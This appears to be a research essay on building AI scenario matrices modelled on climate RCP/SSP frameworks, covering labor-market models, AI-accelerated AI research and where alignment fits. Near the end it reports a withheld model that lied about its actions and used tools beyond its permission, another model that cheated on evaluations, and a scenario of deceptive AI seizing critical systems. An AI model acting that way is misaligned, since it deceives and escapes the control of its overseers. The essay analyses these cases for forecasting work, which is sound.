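The productivity gain is a bigger problem because it is mostly technical and the share leaves it out. Answers from a quarter of the survey's respondents imply a gain of 0.09 or less, and those from another quarter imply 1.02 or more. With AI doing 12% of the work, the formula for productivity gives about 0.6% for a gain of 0.09 and 7.3% for a gain of 1.02.

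Multiplying the share by the gain would give a better predictor of GDP but a worse predictor of job losses. When a company automates a task, the worker loses the entire wage for that task, even if the company saves only 1%. Korinek and colleagues calculate a case that keeps the reach, adoption and productivity of the substantial scenario but assumes that AI replaces workers 90% of the time, no new human tasks appear, re-employment is slower and capital is scarce. GDP is still 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labor income falls by the equivalent of 4.3% of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the economy's gain.

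### What the model leaves out

The figures for the extreme scenario assume that nobody reacts to it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, lists policy responses, business cycles, weak demand, financial disruption and catastrophic risks among the model's omissions. The model also leaves out highly capable robots.

Leaving out new policy is reasonable in a baseline, and the SSPs do the same, but leaving out weak demand is harder to justify. If almost 12% of the workforce were unemployed, people would spend less, and companies that had nothing to do with AI would lay off staff too. The model can't produce these further layoffs, so its unemployment figures may be too low if the rest of the scenario is right.

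According to Anthropic, the economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about more basic matters. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

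### A chain from investment back to investment

Korinek and colleagues fix the path of AI in advance, so a richer economy doesn't buy better AI. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, include that link. Their model, developed at Epoch AI, calls itself an integrated assessment model, and its steps correspond fairly well to those of a climate projection:

| Step | Climate | GATE |
|---|---|---|
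| 1 | The economy produces emissions | The economy invests in chips, chip research and better algorithms |
| 2 | Emissions build up in the air, while oceans and forests absorb part of them | Investment builds up a stock of effective compute, while 30% of the hardware wears out each year |
| 3 | Concentrations determine forcing | Effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do |
| 4 | Earth system models compute the effect on temperature and rainfall | A production function computes the effect on output |
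| 5 | Standard scenarios leave out the effect of warming on the economy | Higher output pays for more investment |

The share of automatable tasks takes the place of forcing in this chain. In step 3, the model assumes that the share stays at 10% until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute until it reaches 100%. With the default settings, the rise starts at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP and ends at 10³⁶·⁵, so each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points. At 10³³ FLOP, AI could do 47% of all tasks.

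The weakest step is estimating how much effective compute full automation would take. The figure of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP comes from Cotra's 2020 forecast, and users can choose anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. AI with 10³³ FLOP of effective compute can do every task if the requirement is 10³³, but only about 14% of tasks if it is 10⁴¹. By comparison, the top of the likely range for climate sensitivity is only 1.6 times the bottom.

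Step 4 is better grounded in economic research. Tasks in the model complement one another, so the ones AI can't do limit the gains from automating the others. In an example from *GATE*, unlimited labor on a third of all tasks raises total output only 2.25-fold.

The two chains differ most at step 5. Climate scenarios can omit the feedback, but in GATE it funds much of the progress in AI. A version without this link would need an investment path set by hand. The metric therefore fails the condition of weak feedback, except in scenarios that cover only a few years, such as the one by Korinek and colleagues.

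GATE also allows for little variation between societies, so in a matrix it would supply rows but only one column. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest and where to use AI to make people as well off as possible over time, and AI takes over a task as soon as that is worthwhile. Users can tax hardware or cap the size of training runs, but they can't add competition between companies racing one another or a law that only humans may serve as judges.

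GATE's modules can be separated, and Erdil and colleagues designed the one that computes AI progress so that other economists could connect it to their own models. Someone could take the automatable share from GATE, choose a level of adoption, and use the labor market model of Korinek and colleagues to calculate unemployment. No other candidate metric comes this close to meeting the condition that models be available.

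### One threshold for every task

Both models draw partly on an older, simpler idea. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank all human tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs to do them. Technical progress raises the threshold below which machines can do every task, and only people can do the rest.

Their four scenarios differ mainly in how complex human work is. In all four, according to the summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the threshold advances at a preset rate. In the business-as-usual scenario, there are always more complex tasks left to automate. If each doubling of the threshold automates a tenth of the remaining tasks, for instance, 35% are still left after ten doublings. Output then grows at a familiar rate of about 2% a year. In two other scenarios, human work has a maximum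 complexity, which machines reach in 20 years in one and five years in the other. Wages collapse as machines approach that maximum. In the fourth, a burst of automation depresses wages, which recover later because a long tail of hard tasks remains.

Wages can collapse well before AI can do everything. Suppose a unit of capital does as much work as a unit of labor. Capital (K) spreads over the automatable share of tasks, s, and workers (L) crowd into the rest. Labor stays scarcer than capital as long as

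L / (1 − s) > K / s

is false, which means that s is below K / (K + L). With four units of capital for every unit of labor, the turning point is 80%. Beyond it, some workers have to compete with machines for automatable tasks, and the wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work. A rise from 75% to 85% could therefore do far more harm to workers than a rise from 55% to 65%. More investment moves the turning point up, so the outcome depends on whether capital grows faster than automation advances.

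The threshold also combines technical limits with social choices. Korinek and Suh note that a task may count as too complex because people choose not to automate it, as they might with the work of priests, judges or lawmakers. If a country later allowed machines to serve as judges, the automatable share would rise without any improvement in AI.

Uneven ability causes a different problem, because developers can change the order in which AI learns to do tasks. If the order depended only on what is hard for machines, it wouldn't matter that AI can prove theorems but struggles to make coffee, since making coffee would just come later. But suppose developers concentrate on office software in one future and on robots in another, and AI does 30% of the work in both. Accountants look for jobs as electricians in the first future, but some of those jobs are also gone in the second. The large wage gains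 outside cognitive occupations in the extreme scenario depend on robots making little progress.

In GATE, spending can change how soon tasks are automated, but not in what order. Korinek and Suh analyze cognitive and physical tasks separately in an extension, which helps, but this gives two thresholds rather than a single metric.

### A good measure for economists only

The share of work done by AI predicts economic effects well because it already includes decisions about adoption, but this also makes it a poor way to separate technology from society. Using it to label the rows of a matrix would be like sorting climate scenarios by crop losses. An economist could predict food prices from the label, but a 10% loss could result from severe warming with good irrigation or mild warming with none.

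A security analyst would learn even less from this share. In the starting values used by Korinek and colleagues, AI performed 1.4% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. Yet it could already complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, and a criminal needs only one such system. Using AI to break into a bank would also add nothing to a share weighted by wages. The share also does not measure whether an AI system follows instructions or resists being shut down. A dangerous system could be doing hardly any of the economy's work because it is still inside its developer's laboratory.

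The automatable share would be a better label for the rows, with adoption moved to the columns. It would still need a limit on computation per task, because AI can do some tasks only with a great deal of it. The default settings of *GATE* let a system use up to 100,000 times the minimum compute on a task, which increases what it can do as much as a training run about 300 times larger would. That can add 38 percentage points to the automatable share. There is also no reliable way to measure the share, because usage records also reflect adoption, ratings depend on the raters' judgment, and estimates from compute can range from 14% to 100% for the same system.

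Both shares also stop at 100%, so a scenario in which AI barely matches people at every task would fall in the same row as one in which it far surpasses them.

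## What would be gained by separating technical progress from stories about society?

None of the four candidate metrics works as well for AI as forcing does for climate, but even rough labels for the technical trajectories could save a lot of work. Four technical trajectories and five societal storylines need only nine descriptions and can be combined in 20 ways. An author who writes each combination as a separate story has to write 20 stories and revise them all if AI progresses faster or slower than expected.

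The work saved depends on other people using the parts, as climate researchers did. In 2020, three years after the complete SSPs appeared, O'Neill and colleagues counted more than 1,370 analyses that used them. More than 890 papers used the population figures, more than 780 the GDP figures, and more than 580 the stories themselves. Only about half of the analyses combined an SSP with an RCP, so the SSPs were useful even to researchers who didn't need the RCPs.

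These counts show that the framework was popular, but not that it improved the research. O'Neill had also helped to design it. The parts were less useful outside climate research. The international panel on biodiversity used the scenarios in its global assessment, found that they lacked information on the relationship between people and nature, and began developing its own framework. Standard societies for AI could have the same problem if economists wrote them and hospitals or police forces had to use them.

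### Who would run what?

The climate matrix let research groups work in parallel, as its designers had intended. Climate modelers used the RCPs for the IPCC's 2013 report, four years before the SSPs were complete.

AI research also has groups that could work in parallel. Organizations such as Epoch AI and METR measure AI and extrapolate its progress, while economists, security analysts and government departments want to know its effects. Some of these users might divide an AI matrix as follows:

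| User | Takes from the row | Takes from the column | Would run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor economist | Which tasks AI can do, and at what cost | Speed of adoption, wage setting, retraining | A labor market model like that of Korinek and colleagues |
| Cybersecurity analyst | Which attacks AI can carry out alone | Speed of software updates, number of security specialists | Threat models, mostly informal |
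| Electricity planner | Computing power in use, energy per operation | Planning rules, pace of grid construction | Existing models of power demand |
| Health department | What AI can do in diagnosis and paperwork | Staffing, data systems, liability rules | Interviews and workshops |

The economist and the electricity planner could start soon, but the security analyst has much less to work with. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for models that trace the path from an AI capability to its effects on society. Such models would carry uncertainty through each step and identify where a small change in context greatly changes the outcome. The columns describe that context, so these models would need both axes from the start.

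Waiting is a bigger problem in AI than it was in climate research. If time horizons double about every three months, then by the time an economist has waited a year for a finished scenario, horizons will be about 16 times as long as the one the scenario starts from.

Projections of technical progress also go out of date faster than stories about society. The Government Office for Science rewrote every scenario for its 2026 set. Climate researchers had less to redo when they updated the SSPs in 2024. According to Hausfather, they raised the population of SSP2 in 2100 by a billion, to 9.9 billion, and lowered income per person by 10 to 25% in most pathways, but the storylines remained similar. A country's labor laws and hospitals change more slowly than its best AI model. Researchers could therefore replace the technical rows of an AI matrix every few months and keep the social columns for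 years.

### Sorting other people's studies

A shared scale also helps people make sense of existing research. The review *Climate change, malaria and neglected tropical diseases* covers papers that used four different families of IPCC scenarios, released between 2000 and 2022. Its chart lines up the scenarios by their closest RCP, so a reader can see when an old paper and a new one assume a similar climate. Some rows, such as 7.0 W/m², were not among the original RCPs, but a numerical scale has room for additions. The papers still differed so much in design, outcomes and quality that the reviewers did not try to combine their results into one estimate.

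Someone reviewing research on AI and employment has no such chart. One study might assume today's chatbots, a second might assume AI that can do half of all tasks, and a third might assume AGI by its own definition. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to differences in what people are forecasting. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Sorting forecasts by row and column would remove the disagreement that comes from forecasting different things and make the other kind easier to examine.

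Small studies have the most to gain from this separation. *Enhancing engagement between the population, environment, and climate research communities* (Hunter and O'Neill 2014) suggested that demographers use the SSP categories in local case studies so that others could generalize from them. Likewise, a trial of AI tutors in one town would be more useful elsewhere if the researchers stated what level of AI and what kind of society it represented.

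Researchers can also hold one axis fixed and vary the other. *Future socioeconomic conditions may have a larger impact than climate change*, a study of nutrients flowing into the Baltic Sea in the 2050s, reached the conclusion in its title after comparing SSP1, SSP2 and SSP5, all under RCP8.5. SSP1 isn't normally paired with such high forcing, but the researchers thought the combination plausible by mid-century if melting Arctic peatland released more greenhouse gases. O'Neill and colleagues report that climate impact studies, in fields from health to water, often find that society's choices are the most important driver of risk. A security analyst could similarly apply one estimate of what AI can do in a cyberattack to several countries with different defenses.

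Many researchers don't use the table this way. *Health in the New Scenarios for Climate Change Research* presented the matrix as a toolkit from which researchers could build scenarios to suit their questions, unlike the ready-made packages of SRES. Yet *Projecting long-term excess risks of major infectious diseases*, a study of Thailand from January 2026, uses four standard pairs, from SSP1 with 2.6 W/m² to SSP5 with 8.5 W/m². Society and climate both differ from one pair to the next, so a disease model that used both halves of each pair couldn't show which one caused a difference in infections. An AI matrix would need to make the less obvious combinations easy to use, or people would choose the obvious ones there too.

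### Four generations in one climate model

Hausfather took the highest scenario from each of the last four generations and ran them all through the same simple climate model, FaIR:

| Highest scenario | Published | Warming in 2100 (°C) | 5–95% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES A1FI | 2000 | 4.6 | 3.5–6.1 |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9 | 3.7–6.5 |
| SSP5-8.5 | Late 2010s | 4.6 | 3.5–6.2 |
| High | 2026 | 3.3 | 2.6–4.4 |

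The top of the range barely moved for almost two decades and then fell by more than a degree. Most of the fall comes from lower emissions. The High scenario emits about 3,820 billion tons of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, half as much as SSP5-8.5. Better climate science can't explain the fall, because the model was the same each time.

Hausfather also separates changes in the world from changes in how people describe the worst case. Today's policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than SSP5-8.5. He attributes roughly 0.7°C of that difference to progress in cutting emissions, and the rest to SSP5-8.5 never having been a likely outcome.

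The matrix is only part of the reason this comparison is possible, since A1FI is older than both the matrix and the RCPs. The comparison works because a ton of carbon dioxide meant the same in 2000 as in 2026, and because each scenario's emissions were published separately from its story. Even so, Hausfather had to fill some gaps. For A1FI, he used RCP8.5's figures for the gases that form ozone.

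Nobody can do this for AI scenario sets that reset their scales to the present. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, written in 2023, included a scenario called AI Wild West, whose closest successor in the 2026 set is Open Frontier. The office lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 to show that AI progress slows down in this future. But a score of 1 in the new set still means AI substantially more capable than that of 2026. The AI imagined for 2030 may therefore have become more capable even though its score fell. Readers can compare the two descriptions, but they have no numbers to put through a model.

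A set of scenarios that states its trajectories in hours of human work, as the OECD's does, is easier to check later. METR's changes to its task collection would still make this harder, but someone could test the old and new AI systems on the same tasks.

### An invented example

The next table uses invented numbers to show why it matters whether authors fill in all the cells. It gives the unemployment that AI causes at two levels of capability, in a society that retrains displaced workers well and in one that retrains them badly.

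| | Low capability | High capability | Added by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong retraining** | 0.5% | 3% | 2.5 points |
| **Weak retraining** | 1% | 12% | 11 points |
| **Prevented by strong retraining** | 0.5 points | 9 points | |

More capable AI raises unemployment by 2.5 percentage points in one society and 11 in the other, so the average increase of 6.75 points doesn't match the effect in either society.

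Suppose that two authors use the same table, but each writes only two stories. The first author contrasts limited AI in the well-prepared society with very capable AI in the badly prepared one, and unemployment rises from 0.5% to 12%. The second contrasts limited AI in the badly prepared society with very capable AI in the well-prepared one, and unemployment rises from 1% to 3%. Readers of the first pair will think that AI progress is a disaster for workers, while readers of the second will think that it hardly matters.

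The first author can't say how much of the 11.5-point rise is due to AI. If capability increases first, it adds 2.5 points and the loss of retraining adds 9. If retraining deteriorates first, its loss adds 0.5 points and capability adds 11. Each factor amplifies the other's effect, so there is no single correct way to divide the total between them.

A full table is also useful to a government that can't predict AI progress. Suppose good retraining costs as much as two points of unemployment would. It isn't worth the money if AI stays limited, but it is a bargain if AI becomes very capable. With p as the chance of high capability, the program breaks even when

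0.5 × (1 − p) + 9 × p = 2

which gives p = 1.5 / 8.5, or about 18%. Ministers who disagree about whether the chance is 30% or 80% can still agree to pay for retraining. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have made too little use of forecasts partly because a forecast alone doesn't show how a decision would change the outcome. They recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, and each cell of a matrix answers one.

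### What should the columns measure?

The SSPs differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to climate change. AI already has a possible counterpart to the second. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well a country could withstand the misuse of advanced AI. It argues that developers' risk assessments rely too heavily on tests of the model and give too little attention to the society where it will be deployed.

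Their framework sorts measurable indicators into three categories. They tried it out on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks:

| Category | What it covers | Examples from Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that expose a society to harm | 97.1% internet penetration; 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 |
| Coping capacity | Resources for response and recovery right after an attack | A cyber response center that works around the clock; medical stockpiles that one assessment calls too small |
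| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that make harm less likely or less severe | Only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024; no required screening of synthetic DNA before sale |

One proposed use already has the form of a matrix, with capabilities as rows and social conditions as columns. The same hacking ability in a model may deserve less concern in a country that is resilient to cyberattacks than in one with poor defenses, where the developer might set the model to refuse more requests.

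The trial also showed that the framework is far from being able to place a country on an axis. Gandhi and colleagues didn't calculate a total score. Without figures for other countries or a definition of adequate resilience, they couldn't tell whether Australia's results were good enough. They considered adding loss of control over AI as another risk, but found that nobody had yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. The framework doesn't cover unemployment either.

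Scenario authors would have to extend the framework over time, because it describes a country at one moment and a storyline has to run for years. Climate researchers have made a similar extension by projecting measures of governance along the SSPs. They found that building the capacity to cope with the projected climate risks might take three decades even under the optimistic SSP1 and SSP5.

The other change is to remove indicators that depend on AI. Gandhi and colleagues count the number and severity of cyberattacks as part of vulnerability, and AI-based cyber defense as part of adaptive capacity. More capable AI could change both indicators even if the society stayed the same. The SSPs leave out flood damage for the same reason.

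The SSPs' other dimension, challenges to mitigation, is harder to translate to AI. In the climate matrix, mitigation moves the world to a lower row, and adaptation reduces the harm within a given row. Gandhi and colleagues include "mitigating" risks under adaptive capacity, but they mean making an attack less likely or less severe in a particular country, so all three of their categories would count as adaptation in the matrix.

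The closest AI equivalent of climate mitigation would be slowing AI progress or stopping it at a chosen level. How hard that would be depends on how many developers are near the frontier, who controls the chip supply, and whether rival governments can verify an agreement. The analogy is imperfect because forcing is an unwanted by-product of the economy, whereas capability is what AI companies sell. A society that holds back AI may also give up new medicines. Some people would therefore use "mitigation" to mean making AI safer at the same level of capability, but that wouldn't move a scenario to another row. Using a different word for slowing or stopping progress, such as "restraint", would avoid the confusion.

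Restraint and adaptation give four starting points for storylines. This is only a sketch:

| | Easy to adapt | Hard to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to restrain AI** | Few developers, agreements that governments can verify, strong public services | The same agreements, but outdated software and weak public services in most countries |
| **Hard to restrain AI** | Many developers and rival governments, but rich and well-prepared institutions | The same rivalry, and governments that struggle with attacks or mass layoffs |

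The top right cell resembles SSP4 and the bottom left SSP5. The two dimensions also involve different countries. The Government Office for Science considers American and Chinese laboratories the only ones with the resources to develop AGI within five years, so restraint depends mainly on two governments, while every country has to adapt. Australia, which doesn't develop the most advanced models, could prepare extremely well and still have little influence over which row the world ends up in.

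Each storyline would also need a few numbers, as the SSPs have for population and economic growth. Speed of adoption is an obvious choice, and the Government Office for Science has a rough scale for it. In Slow Burn, AI spreads at about the pace of electricity in the early twentieth century. In Open Frontier it spreads like the internet, and in Augmented Growth like smartphones in the 2010s. The office pairs each pace with one scenario, but a matrix could also combine the pace of electricity with very capable AI.

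### A health department that took AI as given

The British health department separated technical progress from stories about society on a small scale when it adapted the government scenarios. Officials took high capability as given, then extended the three scenarios they had chosen further into the future.

They then worked out what the remaining uncertainties meant for health and social care. Access came to mean whether the system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale, and whom it would depend on if it did. Adoption included the risk of getting locked into one company's platform. Global cooperation covered whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it. For each scenario, the department looked at the effects on patients, staff, equity, the health system and the care system. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector to find out whether the scenarios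 were credible and what was missing from them.

The department did not need its own AI forecasters for this, and a clinician could discuss the risks of a purchasing contract without taking a position on when AGI will arrive. Asking the same questions about every scenario also made the answers comparable.

But the officials didn't hold capability constant, since Take-Off has more capable AI than the other two scenarios. If a staffing plan failed only in Take-Off, the cause could be the AI or the arms race around it. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are a fairer comparison, but they differ on all five of the office's other scores. To find out whether adoption alone would make the plan fail, the department could write a version of Augmented Growth in which only adoption changes. That would require new assumptions about hospitals, but no new forecast of AI.

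## What would that separation hide?

A scenario for a hospital can reasonably hold AI fixed while varying adoption, because hospitals have little influence on what AI companies build next. This is harder to defend for a whole society, because how people use AI and react to it changes how fast it improves. The effect is strongest inside AI companies, which use AI to help build its successors.

### AI that helps to build the next AI

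The clearest account of this loop is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*. It follows a leading AI company through five steps:

1. Programmers and AI systems write code, and the company's chips run experiments. Together they determine how many experiments the company can finish.
2. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment is worth. The number of experiments multiplied by taste is the research effort.
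3. Research effort makes the company's software more efficient.
4. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute.
5. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and improves its taste, so the next round of research goes faster.

The third step has diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy ideas first. With S for software efficiency, the model assumes that

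growth rate of S ∝ research effort / S^β

where β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the company needs twice the effort to maintain its pace each time S doubles. Suppose one doubling takes six months. If better AI triples the research effort by the end of it, the next doubling takes about four months and the one after that less than three. If the effort grows by only half, the next two take about eight and eleven months, and the loop dies down.

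Faster coding alone can't keep the loop going for long, since the company has limited compute for experiments. After AI takes over all the coding, further acceleration depends mainly on research taste. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best human researcher to far surpassing people at almost everything within months. In others, progress stalls until the company gets more chips. Only some of the model's settings come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

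### One company at twice its old pace

There is now evidence that the loop has started. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. The investigation took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. A scenario set with training compute on its rows would therefore not have shown the acceleration.

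Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in the speed of research. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Compute and software both contribute to progress, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that each contributes half. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three. Improving software takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labor has to increase by the square of the software speedup, or four- to ninefold. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report.

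The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyzes the tests, and 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the loop described above.) The faster trend becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Anyone who uses public models to place the present in a row of the matrix may therefore place it too low.

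*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculates that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of that much acceleration by November 2026 was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model. All the forecasters now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. In December 2025, the model's forecast for the full automation of coding, an easier milestone, was about 2032.

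The update kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimates, which gave a median date of February 2027. The median was later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speedup in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several methods agree on the shift toward earlier dates, so it is better supported than any particular month, but those methods share much of the same evidence from Anthropic.

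### Feedbacks that take decades and feedbacks that take months

Climate change also feeds back on itself, for instance when warmer forests absorb less carbon. In the earlier example, uncertainty about how much carbon stays in the air changed forcing by about 0.3 W/m² over 75 years. METR estimates a doubling of pace in about a year for Anthropic.

The 2026 climate scenarios suggest a partial solution. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that most simulations now start from emissions, so the climate model computes the carbon feedback itself. The rows of an AI matrix could likewise include the research loop. A modeler would specify chips and staff, and something like the AI Futures Model would calculate the rest.

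That would still leave out society's reaction. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the forecasters then call for one, ideally a pause across the industry followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments took that advice, progress would no longer follow the forecast. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose companies would have to slow down, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

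Climate scenarios start from a baseline without policy and add policy afterwards. The same approach could work for AI if society reacted slowly. But a government that slows AI in 2027 changes the technical trajectory for 2028, and *GATE* shows that investors can change it too, by responding to AI progress with more funding. An economist who uses a baseline like this for AI has to assume that nobody reacts to the large effects they are calculating.

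### What if the rows had no dates?

The best way to deal with the problem of feedback is to ask what happens once AI reaches a given level, rather than when it will get there. Climate researchers do this with global warming levels. In each simulation, they find the first 20-year period in which the planet is, say, 2°C warmer on average than in the late nineteenth century. They then compare rainfall, heat waves and other conditions during that period across simulations.

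Scenarios can reach the same level of warming at very different dates. By the best estimates in the IPCC's 2021 report, the 20-year period in which warming averages 2°C is 2032–2051 under SSP5-8.5 and 2043–2062 under SSP2-4.5. Extreme heat is much the same in both periods: a hot day that came once a decade in the late nineteenth century comes between five and six times a decade at 2°C. A researcher can use that figure without knowing the emissions path or the climate sensitivity, so revising either doesn't make the research obsolete.

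An AI version would, for example, estimate unemployment or cyberattacks in a given society when AI can do month-long software projects. Moving the forecast for that capability from 2032 to 2027 would then change little in the study except its date. This would be a real gain for AI research, because forecasts change faster than researchers can finish studies.

The method works less well for effects that depend on history. At a steady 2°C, the sea rises by roughly half a meter by 2100 and by 2 to 6 meters over 2,000 years, because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly. Companies and schools also respond slowly to AI. Suppose AI passes through the same levels in two futures, but takes three years to move from one level to the next in the first and nine months in the second. If retraining a displaced worker takes two years, most workers in the slow future finish before the next wave of layoffs.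 In the fast one, AI advances two more levels before they finish, and the jobs they were training for may be gone.

Some rules also depend on the speed of progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is reached when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon reach that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. A matrix without dates couldn't show when the rule applies.

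The society in a column also changes with time. Britain in 2027 has different hospitals and a different power grid from Britain in 2035, so each cell must specify a year for its society even if it specifies none for its AI. Climate researchers have the same difficulty when they combine a warming level with an SSP.

Finally, someone has to define the levels, which is harder for AI than for climate, where modelers can average temperatures. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to the full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They instead define that milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This is easier to recognize than a score, but it depends partly on what engineers and chips cost, so cheaper chips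 could move the world up a level without any change in what the AI can do.

### The better model that OpenAI held back

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out how AI behaves. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor on two tests of alignment, which measure whether a model does what people want.

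The first was deception, since the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. The second was what OpenAI calls scope authorization, since the model would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

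*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month. So within weeks, one company, in one country and under the same laws, produced a more capable and less trustworthy model. A security analyst who took only the capability score from the row would have expected the new model to be more useful and would have had no reason to expect it to be less honest.

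Bad conduct can also distort the score itself, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating did in METR's tests.

### Which axis does alignment belong on?

If alignment were added to the rows, they could no longer be ranked, because nobody could say whether a world with honest, moderately capable AI belongs above or below one with deceptive, very capable AI. Yet alignment looks technical, since it is a property of the model that developers can test before release.

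It also looks social, because companies decide how much to spend on safety and which models to withhold. OpenAI's decision fits well in a column on release standards, but the drop in honesty doesn't, because it required no change in society.

Alignment could be added as a third axis, though three levels of it would expand the matrix from 20 cells to 60. The Government Office for Science already scores security separately, but its score combines AI that escapes control with criminals who misuse AI, and the two can require opposite policies.

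It may help to split alignment in two, as climate researchers in effect do with warming. They treat how much people emit as a choice that belongs in the scenario, and how strongly the climate responds as an unknown fact about the world. They run each scenario through models with different climate sensitivities and report the range, rather than giving sensitivity its own axis.

For AI, the effort that companies and governments put into safety would belong in the column. The unknown fact would be how hard it is to make a very capable model behave well, and an analyst would work out each cell at least twice, once assuming it is easy and once assuming it is hard. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra involved both the difficulty and the effort. Training produced more deception than OpenAI wanted, and OpenAI then gave up a product because of it.

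This works for the lower rows, where badly behaved AI deletes files or oversteps its permissions. It works much less well in the top row, because nobody has a range for the difficulty of alignment comparable to the agreed likely range for climate sensitivity. In the British scenario Take-Off, deceptive AI has gained significant control over critical systems. If alignment were easy, the same cell might contain an economic boom. A range from boom to catastrophe is too wide to help a planner much, so the top row probably needs alignment as a separate axis.

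### Would a second number be enough?

A frontier score describes the best AI in existence, which few people may have access to. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that AI companies have stronger models than they release and estimates, very roughly, that they run their AI with 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. The score also leaves out how many copies are running and how far freely available models lag behind.

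The lag between the best AI and open-weight models seems the most useful second number for a security analyst, but measuring it in months is a mistake because the same lag can mean very different gaps in capability. Suppose the best AI has a time horizon of 12 hours, horizons double every three months, and open-weight models are six months behind. Their horizon is then 3 hours. If horizons instead double every six weeks, the same six-month lag puts them at 45 minutes. It would be better to give each row two capability levels on the same scale, one for the best AI and one for the best AI that anyone can download.

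The two pairs of British scenarios with equal capability make a good test. Slow Burn and Open Frontier differ sharply in security, mainly because of open-weight models. A second capability level should distinguish them, though perhaps only barely. The Government Office for Science writes that the gap between open and proprietary models has narrowed in Slow Burn and narrowed "significantly" in Open Frontier. Without numbers, it is hard to know whether that difference alone could account for so much more crime and loss of control.

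The second number doesn't distinguish the other pair, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which differ in how much AI costs to run. The levels of the best AI and the best downloadable AI don't determine that cost or how many copies can run.

A third number would fix this, but it wouldn't show who controls the copies. A hundred million copies could belong to one government or to a million small companies. The British distribution score is meant to cover control as well, but it combines control with price. At one end, a few companies dominate and charge high prices, and at the other, many companies compete and everyone can afford AI. A monopoly could plausibly sell excellent AI cheaply to the whole world, which would fit neither end.

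The best reply is that a row can contain more than its label. Each RCP specified a set of greenhouse gases and land uses, though its name gave only the total forcing. An AI row could come with a data sheet listing the level of the best open-weight model, the stock of chips and the cost of running the AI. Economists and security analysts would each take the figures they need, and the matrix would still have two axes.

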